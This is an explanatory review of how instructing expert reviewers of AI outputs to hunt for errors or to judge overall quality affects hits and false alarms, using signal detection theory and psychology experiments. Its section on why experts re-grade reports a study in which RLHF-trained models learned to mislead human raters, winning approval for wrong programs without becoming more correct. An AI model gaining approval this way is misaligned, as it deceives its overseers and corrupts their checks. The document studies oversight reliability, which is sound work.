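# Asking expert reviewers of AI outputs to find errors or to judge overall quality: effects on detection and false alarms

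## The two instructions and the measures of accuracy

In expert re-grading, specialists judge an AI model's outputs a second time, and developers use their verdicts as the standard for checking ordinary raters. The specialists, such as mathematicians reading proofs or programmers reading code, work from a written brief. Some briefs ask them to find errors, while others ask for a single judgement of the whole output. The choice may affect how many subtle mistakes the experts catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly fault. No randomised experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of brief among expert reviewers of model outputs, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as code review, peer review and auditing, where researchers use different terms for the same quantities.

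### One proof and three briefs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs that language models had written, mostly for competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded them. One recurrent fault was the reversal of an inequality sign without justification, and the example in the paper comes from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The problem concerns three positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose product is 1. R1 set out to show that

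(*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + 1) + (*b* + *c*)/(*b* + *c* + 1) + (*c* + *a*)/(*c* + *a* + 1) ≥ 2.

R1 started from the standard theorem that the arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean. It correctly derived from this that the left-hand side is at least 3 − *S*/3, where *S* is the sum of the cube roots of *a*, *b* and *c*. It then used the theorem again and correctly showed that *S* is at least 3. Finally, it substituted 3 for *S* and concluded that the left-hand side is at least 3 − 1 = 2.

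That last step is invalid. *S* enters with a minus sign, so a larger *S* makes 3 − *S*/3 smaller, and R1 had shown only that its lower bound is at most 2. For *a* = 8, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/8, *S* is 3.5 and the bound is about 1.83, which doesn't prove the claim. The claim is true (for these numbers the left-hand side is about 2.32), so a reviewer who only tests it on a few values will not notice the error.

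An expert might receive this proof with any of three briefs:

- Holistic: "Read the proof and decide whether it is acceptable as a solution. Give one verdict on the whole."
- Flaw-seeking: "Search the proof for errors. Report each one you find and the line where it occurs."
- Targeted: "Check the direction of every inequality sign, and report any step where the direction does not follow."

A holistic instruction is a request for one judgement of the output's overall quality or acceptability. A flaw-seeking instruction is a request to search for errors and report them. A targeted instruction is a flaw-seeking instruction that also specifies the kind of flaw, such as reversed signs in a proof or security holes in a program.

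In practice, reviewers' instructions often combine the two forms. Dekoninck and colleagues asked human judges to mark each proof correct or incorrect and add a short justification, which is close to the holistic form, but also let them highlight individual sentences. The same team used a plainly flaw-seeking prompt for a language model that prepared notes for these judges. They told the model to list every issue it could find and not to grade the proof, and warned it, "If you find no issues, you probably did not look closely". In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of grading for university-level proofs, 48 experts gave a score, wrote a justification and marked the location of errors for each solution they graded. When graders follow both kinds of instruction, their accuracy cannot be attributed to either one alone.

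### Why experts re-grade model outputs

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with the predictor. This procedure rewards approval, which a model can gain without becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness on programming problems and on questions about long texts. Raters had ten minutes for a program and three for an answer. After RLHF, they approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often depending on the reward used in training, while correctness barely rose. The share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs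 written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort does not explain the change.

The models in that experiment had seven billion parameters and are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. There is still reason to check the ratings, because they come from the same kind of judgement that the model was trained to satisfy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) also found, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, that raters miss more factual errors in assertive text. Wen and colleagues write that a true standard typically comes from untimed experts, often several together, and that this is too expensive to do at large scale.

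Small errors in long, fluent work can have large consequences. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, the construction on which the other two depended.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that an expert reviews 100 outputs, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound. Each verdict falls into one of four cells.

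| | Flawed outputs (20) | Sound outputs (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports a flaw (22) | Hit: 14 | False alarm: 8 |
| Reviewer reports no flaw (78) | Miss: 6 | Correct rejection: 72 |

An expert who accepts R1's proof commits a miss. (Wen and colleagues call this a "false positive" because they count an approval as a positive.) *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a false alarm. In an early audit of one proof, the auditors objected that a condition had the wrong polarity. Automatic text extraction from the PDF had dropped an overbar, which changed a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the manuscript, so the auditors withdrew it.

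Four rates follow from the table. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer reports as flawed, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer reports as flawed, 8 of 80, or 10%. Prevalence is the true share of flawed outputs in the set, 20%. The apparent error rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer reports as flawed, rightly or wrongly, and in this example it is 22%. The four are connected:

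apparent error rate = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate,

or 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The apparent error rate lies close to the prevalence even though the reviewer misjudged 14 outputs, because the six misses and eight false alarms nearly cancel. A developer who looks only at that one figure could take a mediocre review for an accurate one.

The false-alarm rate differs from the share of error reports that are wrong, because its denominator is the number of sound outputs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had a model prove each of the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, producing 1,395 proofs. An AI judge classed 29 of them as erroneous, and two human experts reviewed these and upheld 26. Three of the 29 reports were therefore wrong, or about 10%, but the false-alarm rate was three in roughly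 1,370 sound proofs, or about 0.2%. The judge's hit rate is unknown because the experts read only a sample of the proofs it passed, and the rest may contain errors.

To calculate both rates, researchers need items that they already know to be correct or flawed. A planted error is a mistake they insert on purpose, such as a reversed sign in a valid proof. A clean control is an item they know to be correct, included to count false alarms.

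Confirming that a clean control really contains no errors is harder than it seems. Dekoninck and colleagues gave about a tenth of their proofs to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges err independently, each has an error rate of about 5%. But most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and when both judges overlook the same error, the calculation counts them as agreeing. The true rate may well be higher. A proof that experts have passed can therefore still contain a flaw, and a more careful reviewer who finds it will be recorded as raising a false alarm. Programs are easier to check because they can be tested. The problems that Wen and colleagues used come with 34 tests on average, though tests can miss bugs too. Computer-checked proofs are more reliable still, but a human must confirm that the formal statement matches the written theorem, as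 Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

In signal detection theory, a reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on both discrimination and the criterion. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells flawed outputs from sound ones, regardless of how readily they report flaws. The criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting a flaw. If two experts have the same slight doubt about R1's last line, but one reports a flaw and the other accepts the proof, they may understand the algebra equally well and differ only in their criterion.

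### What changes along with the wording

Researchers who compare two instructions seldom change only the wording. At least four other things tend to change too, and any of them could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the instruction.

The two instructions differ most visibly in the form of the answer. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark each output yes or no for ten types of error, while a different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Instruction and answer form changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. Counting hits also requires converting each score into a verdict, which depends on the cut-off. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts graded on a scale from 0 to 7 and discussed only differences of more than one point, so grades of 4 and 5 would count as near agreement. Under the rule that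 Dekoninck and colleagues used, where 5 points are enough for a correct proof, the same two grades are opposite verdicts.

A different problem with lists of errors is that an expert can correctly report that a proof is flawed, but for the wrong reason. For example, an expert might fault R1's opening step, which is valid, and miss the error in the last step. This is a hit in a yes/no count, but a miss in a count that requires the right location.

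A brief may also change how many flawed items the reviewer expects. An instruction to search for errors suggests that there are errors to find, and the warning in the prompt quoted above makes this explicit. That expectation suits some sets far better than others. About 57% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus were incorrect, while under 2% of the Euclid proofs were confirmed to be incorrect. If reviewers with a flaw-seeking brief expect many flaws and reviewers with a holistic brief expect few, an experiment compares the effects of expectations as much as those of instructions. Telling both groups the same thing about how common flaws are would reduce this problem.

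Differences in time may also explain differences in results between the two instructions. A line-by-line search usually takes longer than an overall verdict, and extra time may uncover more errors whatever the instruction. Review time varies widely between studies. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes per answer, while the graders of *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours in total. An equal time limit removes the difference but may cut the search short, so researchers do better to record the time as well as control it.

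The threshold for what counts as a flaw is perhaps the hardest thing to hold constant. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus had to accept a proof with a small computational mistake if it was easy to fix, and to reject one that left out algebra-heavy steps. A reviewer told to report every error would list the small mistake, while a reviewer following the judges' rules would pass the proof, and both would have followed their instructions. R1's reversed sign counts as a flaw under either instruction because the argument depends on that sign. Sienicki and Sienicki separate confirmed errors from unresolved gaps, from omissions that a reader can fill, and from checks too shallow to support any judgement. Reviewers can disagree even with such categories. Two who assessed the same OpenAI proof agreed that it contained no confirmed error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major.

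*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, shows a similar pattern. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. These graders knew the questions less well than the specialists who normally grade them, so specialists may agree more often. Still, a comparison of hit rates means little unless both groups use the same definition of a flaw.

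These factors can also change with the material under review. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of evaluation in *Plausibility as Failure*, in which the tasks became harder while the evaluators moved from rating scales to checklists. The evaluators relied more and more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. It is impossible to tell from this design whether the harder tasks or the checklists were responsible.

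### Why hits alone are not enough

Even an experiment that holds all four factors constant can mislead if it contains only flawed outputs. Suppose the table above describes reviewers with a holistic instruction, and reviewers with a flaw-seeking instruction report 18 of the 20 flawed outputs instead of 14, which raises the hit rate from 70% to 90%. This rise is not by itself evidence of better judgement, because a reviewer who called every output flawed without reading it would reach 100%.

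The false alarms on the 80 sound outputs show whether the flaw-seeking reviewers have become better at telling flawed from sound work. If they still raise eight, they have. If they raise 24, their false-alarm rate is 30%, and on the standard calculation their discrimination is the same as under the holistic instruction; they have only lowered their criterion for calling an output flawed. The error rate implied by their verdicts would then be 42%, more than twice the true prevalence, and a developer who used those verdicts as the standard would mark ordinary raters down for approving 24 sound outputs.

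## Predictions from signal detection theory

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. Researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, industrial inspection and jury verdicts, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. For expert reviewers, the theory gives formulas for discrimination and the criterion, and it predicts how hits and false alarms would change if an instruction to look for flaws affected either one.

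### The equal-variance model

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's evidence that an output is flawed as a single number. Flawed outputs usually produce more evidence than sound ones, but correct work can look odd and an error such as a reversed sign can look natural. In the standard model, the evidence from sound outputs and the evidence from flawed outputs follow bell curves of the same width, with the flawed curve centred on a higher value. The reviewer reports a flaw whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The hit rate *H* is the share of flawed outputs whose evidence exceeds the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the corresponding share of sound outputs.

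Researchers observe *H* and *F* and work backwards. The inverse normal function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is about 0.5 and *z*(7%) is about −1.5. The two measures are

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point where the curves cross. A negative c means a leaning towards "yes" (here, reporting a flaw), and a positive c means a leaning towards "no" (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

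The expert in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. With rates of 90% and 30%, d′ would still be 1.81, but c would fall to −0.38. The formulas fail if the expert reports all 20 flawed outputs, because *z*(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats checking AI-assisted work as a detection task, recommends adding half a case to each count, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

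Wording alone can probably move the criterion. Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that experimenters can get observers to change their criterion simply by asking. Jury verdicts are a closer parallel to expert review, since jurors also weigh complex material under written instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1976 analysis by Thomas and Hogue, who found that the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors affected their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants.

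A change in c, however, does not show whether reviewers changed their threshold for reporting an error or saw the output differently. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated observers who judged whether lines were long or short. Arrow tails made the lines look 13% longer or shorter, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, while the observers' cut-off between short and long stayed at 6 cm. The illusion changed c but not d′. Similarly, an instruction to look for flaws might lead experts to report weaker doubts, or it might make every step look more doubtful. The false alarms would be the same in both cases, but a reminder to report only well-supported errors might reduce them only in the first.

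### A worked example

Suppose experts review 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are flawed. The table compares a cautious reviewer with two who find more flaws, one by lowering the criterion and the other by discriminating better between flawed and sound outputs.

| | Cautious reviewer | Lower criterion | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 69% | 69% |
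| False-alarm rate | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| Flawed outputs reported (of 200) | 100 | 138 | 138 |
| Sound outputs reported (of 800) | 53 | 127 | 53 |
| Apparent error rate | 15% | 27% | 19% |
| Share of reported flaws that are real | 65% | 52% | 72% |

The reviewer with the lower criterion finds 38 more flawed outputs than the cautious one but wrongly faults 73 or 74 more sound ones, nearly two extra false alarms for each extra hit. Almost half of that reviewer's reports are wrong. The reviewer with better discrimination also finds 38 more than the cautious one, but without the additional false alarms.

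In the table, the third reviewer's c is lower than the cautious reviewer's, although both wrongly fault 7% of sound outputs. This happens because c is measured from the point where the two curves cross, and that point moves when the curves draw apart. So if c falls while d′ rises, that does not show that reviewers have become more willing to fault sound work, whereas a rise in the false-alarm rate would show it directly.

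Overall accuracy is a poor guide to detection or false alarms. The cautious reviewer judges 84.7% of the outputs correctly and finds 100 of the 200 flawed ones. A still more cautious reviewer, with the same d′ and a c of 1.1, would also judge 84.7% correctly but would find only 73 of the flawed outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when people take advice from AI systems, measures of accuracy and of agreement with the AI can likewise conceal a shift in how much evidence people require.

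A lower criterion also helps most with the errors that are hardest to see. Suppose the flawed outputs include obvious errors, with a d′ of 2.5, and subtle ones, with a d′ of 1.0. The reviewer doesn't know in advance which kind an output contains, so the same criterion applies to both. When the false-alarm rate rises from 7% to 16%, the hit rate rises from 84% to 93% for obvious errors and from 31% to 50% for subtle ones. A developer who saw experts find many more subtle errors under a new brief might conclude that it had made them better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, even though it had only made them more willing to report errors.

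### The best criterion

Whether a lower criterion is a mistake depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of error costs. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should report a flaw when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

β = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

and *p* is the prevalence. (The fuller formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds the value of a correct acceptance to the cost of a false alarm, and the value of a hit to the cost of a miss.) In the equal-variance model, evidence that lies *x* standard deviations above the crossing point is e^(d′*x*) times as likely to come from a flawed output. The best criterion is therefore c = ln(β)/d′.

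If the prevalence is 20% and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 4 and the best c for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 is 0.92. The cautious reviewer in the table has a lower c, which would be ideal if a miss were 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A c of 0.25 would be ideal if a miss were about 2.75 times as bad.

The harm done by a miss or a false alarm depends on how the verdict is used. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, a false alarm leads to a suitcase search, while a miss can lead to an explosion. A false alarm in re-grading also does little harm if a second expert checks every reported flaw, but it does more if the report goes straight into the reference standard. Radiologists once had a similar problem when they classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the remedy was to have them examine all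 images with a low criterion first and then re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

### Believed prevalence

Reviewers do not know the true prevalence, so the *p* they use is whatever the brief and their experience lead them to expect. Suppose two groups of experts differ only in this expectation. The first correctly believes that 20% of the outputs are flawed, while the second has a brief implying that half are. Both have a d′ of 1.5 and treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. The best criterion for the first group is 0.92. For the second group, β is 1, so the criterion falls to 0. On the same 1,000 outputs, the first group would report 43% of the flawed outputs and 5% of the sound ones, for an apparent error rate of 12%. The second would report 77% and 23%, for an apparent error rate of 34%, and fewer than half of its reported flaws would be real.

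Real reviewers would probably differ less than this. Landy reports that when prevalence or payoffs become lopsided, people typically move their criterion toward the theoretical optimum but not all the way to it.

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In one simulated baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. The criterion was much higher at low prevalence, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ did not differ reliably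 (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

The experiments in that analysis changed how often targets appeared, whereas a brief only changes what reviewers expect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, hundreds of people, many of them medical students, judged images of skin lesions, either 20% or 50% of which showed melanoma, without being told the proportion. With feedback, they adopted a higher criterion when melanoma was rarer. Without feedback, the criterion hardly differed (0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%). Experts who set a reference standard seldom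 get such feedback, because there is no better answer to compare theirs with, so they may be slow to notice that a brief has led them to expect too many or too few flaws.

Several teams have tested the effect of information alone, using radiologists:

- Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images twice, 15 of them abnormal. Before each viewing, they usually gave a number of abnormal images, which could be 9, 15 or 22. The radiologists looked longer when they expected more abnormalities, but their accuracy did not measurably change.
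- Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, told 13 trainees that the prevalence of polyps in a set of bowel videos was 20%, 50% or 80%, when it was always 50%. The trainees correctly identified 71%, 86% and 75% of the polyps respectively, and made incorrect identifications in 30%, 37% and 39% of viewings.
- Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, gave 33 radiologists different clinical histories for the same 47 chest images. The radiologists faulted more healthy images when the history mentioned previous cancer than when it described a visa applicant, and there was no significant gain in detection.

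The null result of Reed and colleagues is weak evidence against a criterion shift, because their accuracy measure separates discrimination from the criterion and would not have shown a change in the criterion alone. The trainees' results fit the theory between 20% and 50%, where hits and false alarms both rose, but not between 50% and 80%. The clinical histories are the closest match to a brief that hints at flaws without giving a number. Their effect should worry a developer most, because they increased false alarms with no clear benefit.

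Earlier experience can also outweigh what people are told. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, trained students to remove dangerous cylinders from a virtual burning building. Students who had trained with many dangerous cylinders kept removing harmless ones even after the experimenters correctly told them to expect fewer hazards. An expert who has spent months grading a weak model may likewise keep expecting many errors from a stronger one, even when told to expect fewer.

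### Many checks in one output

So far the model has treated each output as a single item. A line-by-line search is closer to a series of separate decisions, each of which can produce a false alarm. If a sound proof has 20 steps and the reviewer wrongly faults 1% of sound steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. For a 50-step proof, it is 39%. If the 800 sound outputs in the worked example were all 20-step proofs, this reviewer would wrongly report errors in about 146 of them.

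This calculation assumes that mistakes on different steps are independent, which is probably not entirely true. A reviewer who misunderstands one definition may fault every step that uses it, and this clustering lowers the share of proofs affected. Longer outputs still give reviewers more chances to find fault. Reviewers asked to find flaws are expected to write down small doubts that reviewers judging overall quality can notice but let pass.

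Reviewers could compensate by demanding more evidence before flagging a step, but they would then miss more real errors. To keep false alarms to 5% of sound 20-step proofs, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate per step from 1% to about 0.26%. With a d′ of 3 for single steps, their chance of catching a faulty step would fall from 75% to 58%.

Checking several steps also inflates the hit rate. Suppose that one step of a 20-step proof is wrong and the reviewer has a 75% chance of catching it. The chance that the reviewer reports some flaw in the proof is 79%. The extra four percentage points come from cases where the reviewer misses the error but flags at least one of the 19 sound steps, which still counts as a hit.

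Length may affect judgement in other ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies d′ and c to language models that accept or reject recommendations, offers two competing hypotheses about elaborate explanations. A convincing series of steps might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′. Asserting more steps might instead raise more doubt, which would lower c.

### How an instruction could improve discrimination

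An instruction can change which parts of an output an expert reads and which knowledge they apply, though it cannot teach them mathematics. If a reviewer skips the line that contains an error, the flawed output gives them no more evidence of an error than a sound one would.

Suppose a reviewer who reads the faulty passage closely reports it 90% of the time, and the false-alarm rate is 7% whether or not they read it. A reviewer who reads the faulty passage in 52% of flawed outputs will have a hit rate of 0.52 × 90% + 0.48 × 7%, or about 50%. If a new brief raises that share to 75%, the hit rate becomes 69%. These are the rates of the cautious reviewer and the reviewer with better discrimination in the worked example, so more complete reading alone could explain the rise in d′ from 1.5 to 2.0. The gain would be smaller if the extra reading also produced false alarms.

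Reviewers' beliefs about the prevalence of errors may affect how much they read. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that prevalence affects two thresholds, one for deciding whether an item is a target and one for giving up the search. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, used Bayes' theorem to model how the searcher's belief changes during the search. In a simple case, a 20-step proof contains at most one error, which is equally likely to be in any step, and the reviewer will recognise it on reading it. A reviewer who stops once they put the chance of a remaining error below 5% will read 16 steps if they initially thought an error 20% likely, and 19 steps if they thought it 50% likely. A brief that overstates prevalence could therefore lead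 to both more thorough reading and a lower criterion, and the hit rate alone would not separate the two effects.

A targeted instruction works more directly. An expert who understands inequalities may still accept R1's last line if nothing prompts them to check its direction, much as people who know the story of Noah often fail to object when a question puts Moses on the ark. An instruction to check every inequality sign prompts the expert to use this knowledge. But it may also draw attention away from other errors, so researchers would need to calculate d′ separately for the kind of error named in the instruction and for other kinds.

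The clearest sign of better discrimination is a higher hit rate with an equal or lower false-alarm rate. If both rates rise, researchers have to convert the yes/no verdicts into d′ to tell whether discrimination improved, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. Confidence ratings are more informative. If experts rate each output from 1 (certainly sound) to 5 (certainly flawed), researchers can place the cut-off at four points and calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows every trade-off between hits and false alarms available to that reviewer. If the flaw-seeking instruction only lowers the criterion, its points will fall further along the holistic instruction's curve, but if it improves discrimination, they will fall on a higher curve.

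### Limits of the model

Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption that both bell curves are equally wide "particularly suspect". Flawed outputs may well vary more than sound ones, since their errors range from glaring to nearly invisible. If the flawed curve is one and a half times as wide as the sound one, a reviewer with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 7% has a calculated d′ of 1.5. If this reviewer merely lowers the cut-off until the false-alarm rate is 16%, the hit rate rises to only 63% and the calculated d′ drops to 1.33. An instruction that changed only the criterion would therefore appear to have harmed discrimination. Yes/no verdicts cannot reveal this problem, but confidence ratings can, because the shape of the ROC curve depends on the relative widths.

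If a hit means finding at least one error, the hit rate can overstate detection when an output contains several. For example, a reviewer who has an independent 50% chance of noticing each of three errors in a proof has an 87.5% chance of noticing at least one, but misses half of the errors on average. Counting each error separately solves this but leaves the false-alarm rate with no obvious denominator, because the number of places that could have contained an error but did not is unknown. Radiologists have the same problem with images, and Littlefair and colleagues used a version of ROC analysis designed for it, in which readers may mark several places in one image.

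Another assumption of the model is that every output is either flawed or sound. When experts disagree about whether an omitted step is a flaw, the same report is a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another, so the choice of standard can determine which instruction appears better. Reviewers' own standards may also drift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted coloured dots without feedback. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Reviewers who see fewer serious errors over time might similarly start to report slight ones. This drift is the opposite of the usual effect of low prevalence, and Wolfe's skin-lesion study found only a slight, non-significant sign of it. If it occurs in expert review, the apparent error rate could stay the same while the AI under review improves.

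## Laboratory experiments on noticing errors and lies

Telling reviewers to look for errors could make them better at distinguishing flawed items from sound ones (discrimination), more willing to report a flaw (a lower criterion), or both. These effects are easiest to separate in the laboratory, where experimenters know which items are flawed. Psychologists have measured them in three kinds of task: noticing a wrong name in a question, judging whether a suspect is lying, and telling true headlines from false ones. Most of the interventions they tried made people report more flaws, but few improved discrimination.

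### The Moses illusion

Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", even if they know that the story is about Noah. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that people accept a question when it matches their knowledge closely enough. Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with stories about water, so people miss the substitution, but they would notice if the question named Nixon.

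Kamas and colleagues used dozens of common-knowledge questions, each with a sound version and a distorted one. They chose at random which version each student saw, so the sound version of each question served as a control for the distorted one. Students usually had to answer the sound questions and say "can't say" to the distorted ones. In three of the five experiments, the students later took a test on the underlying facts (such as who took the animals into the Ark), and the analysis included only questions whose facts they knew.

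Experiment 2 comes closest to comparing review instructions. One group of students answered the questions while watching for distortions. The other group only watched for distortions and pressed a button marked "distorted" or "normal". The second group reported 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% in the first, but also wrongly reported 11% of the normal ones, compared with 5%.

To separate discrimination from readiness to report, Kamas and colleagues used two measures that do not assume bell curves. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, they are

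A′ = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / [4*H*(1 − *F*)]

B″D = [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) − *HF*] / [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) + *HF*]

A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. B″D runs from −1 to 1, and in this experiment a positive value means participants were reluctant to report distortions.

The students who only watched for distortions were more willing to report them than those who also answered (B″D was 0.573 against 0.889, a reliable difference). They were not measurably better at recognising distortions, as the difference in A′ (0.827 against 0.792) could easily be due to chance. They also took roughly a second longer over each correct response.

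Part of the difference in readiness probably comes from the answer options. Students who answered the questions could also say "don't know", and did so for 19% of the distorted questions and 23% of the sound ones. The other group had only two buttons. When those replies and the wrong answers are excluded, the question-answering group reported 52% of the distorted questions and 7% of the sound ones, much closer to the other group's 62% and 11%. On the bell-curve model, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5 in both groups, and a c of about 0.7 for the question-answering group and 0.5 for the other group. Both groups knew to look for distortions, so neither resembles a reviewer asked only to judge overall quality.

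The experiment could also have missed a small improvement in discrimination. Kamas and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 500 students to confirm differences as small as those they observed, but Experiment 2 had 52.

### Pointing to the word or recalling the fact

In Experiments 3A and 3B, Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word (MOSES or NOAH) in capitals in half of the questions. This resembles a brief that tells reviewers which line to check but not what might be wrong with it. In Experiment 4, they instead varied the preceding question, which for some students was about something that sets Moses apart from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted, and for others was unrelated.

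| Experiment and condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | A′ | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: answering and watching | 40% | 5% | 0.792 | 1.70 |
| 2: only watching | 62% | 11% | 0.827 | 1.62 |
| 3A: no capitals | 48% | 4% | 0.791 | 2.34 |
| 3A: critical word in capitals | 62% | 9% | 0.831 | 2.23 |
| 3B: no capitals | 53% | 4% | 0.831 | 2.43 |
| 3B: critical word in capitals | 66% | 6% | 0.864 | 2.54 |
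| 4: unrelated question first | 47% | 4% | 0.792 | 2.46 |
| 4: distinguishing question first | 59% | 3% | 0.836 | 2.95 |

(A′ and d′ are averages of individual students' values, so the formulas do not reproduce them from the average rates.)

Capitals made students more willing to report distortions, whether or not the instructions mentioned them. They also reliably raised A′, but not d′. The two measures may disagree because A′ is not fully independent of the criterion. In the earlier worked example, both reviewers have a d′ of 1.5, but A′ is 0.83 for the cautious reviewer and 0.85 for the one with the lower criterion. Some of the apparent gain in discrimination could therefore be a change in the criterion. Much of the illusion also remained, with students answering about 25% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, compared with 34% without capitals.

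Experiment 4 is better evidence of improved discrimination, because the hit rate rose by 12 percentage points with no increase in false alarms. A′ rose reliably, and B″D did not change reliably. d′ rose by about half a standard deviation, but this increase was just short of the usual threshold for significance. A question about something that Moses and Noah have in common did not help. The students had not noticed that the preceding questions were of different types, which may be why they did not become more suspicious in general.

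This result suggests that a targeted instruction may work better if it brings the relevant knowledge to mind than if it only directs attention to a line. For R1's proof, the brief might begin by having the expert work out what happens to 3 − *S*/3 as *S* grows. But this extrapolates from a single experiment with 43 undergraduates and one-sentence questions.

### Effort, frequency and hard-to-read print

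Lack of effort explains little of the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports four experiments, with 914 people in total, that all offered "can't say" as an answer. In the first experiment, people chose it for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the undistorted ones. Later participants could win or lose money depending on their answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly. Paying experts for correct verdicts may likewise do little to help them notice errors.

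However, people have some sense of the errors they miss. In Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, participants first answered under time pressure while doing a second task, then had as long as they wanted to reconsider. Those who fell for the illusion were less confident than people who answered sound questions correctly, even in their hurried first response. Reviewers with a lower criterion would act on these faint doubts. Some participants avoided the illusion in their first response, so noticing an error does not always require extra time.

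Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010, *Memory and the Moses illusion*) varied how common distorted questions were. People caught more distortions when distorted questions were more common, though they still overlooked many. Without the false alarm rate on sound questions, it is unclear whether people read more closely or became more willing to call any question distorted.

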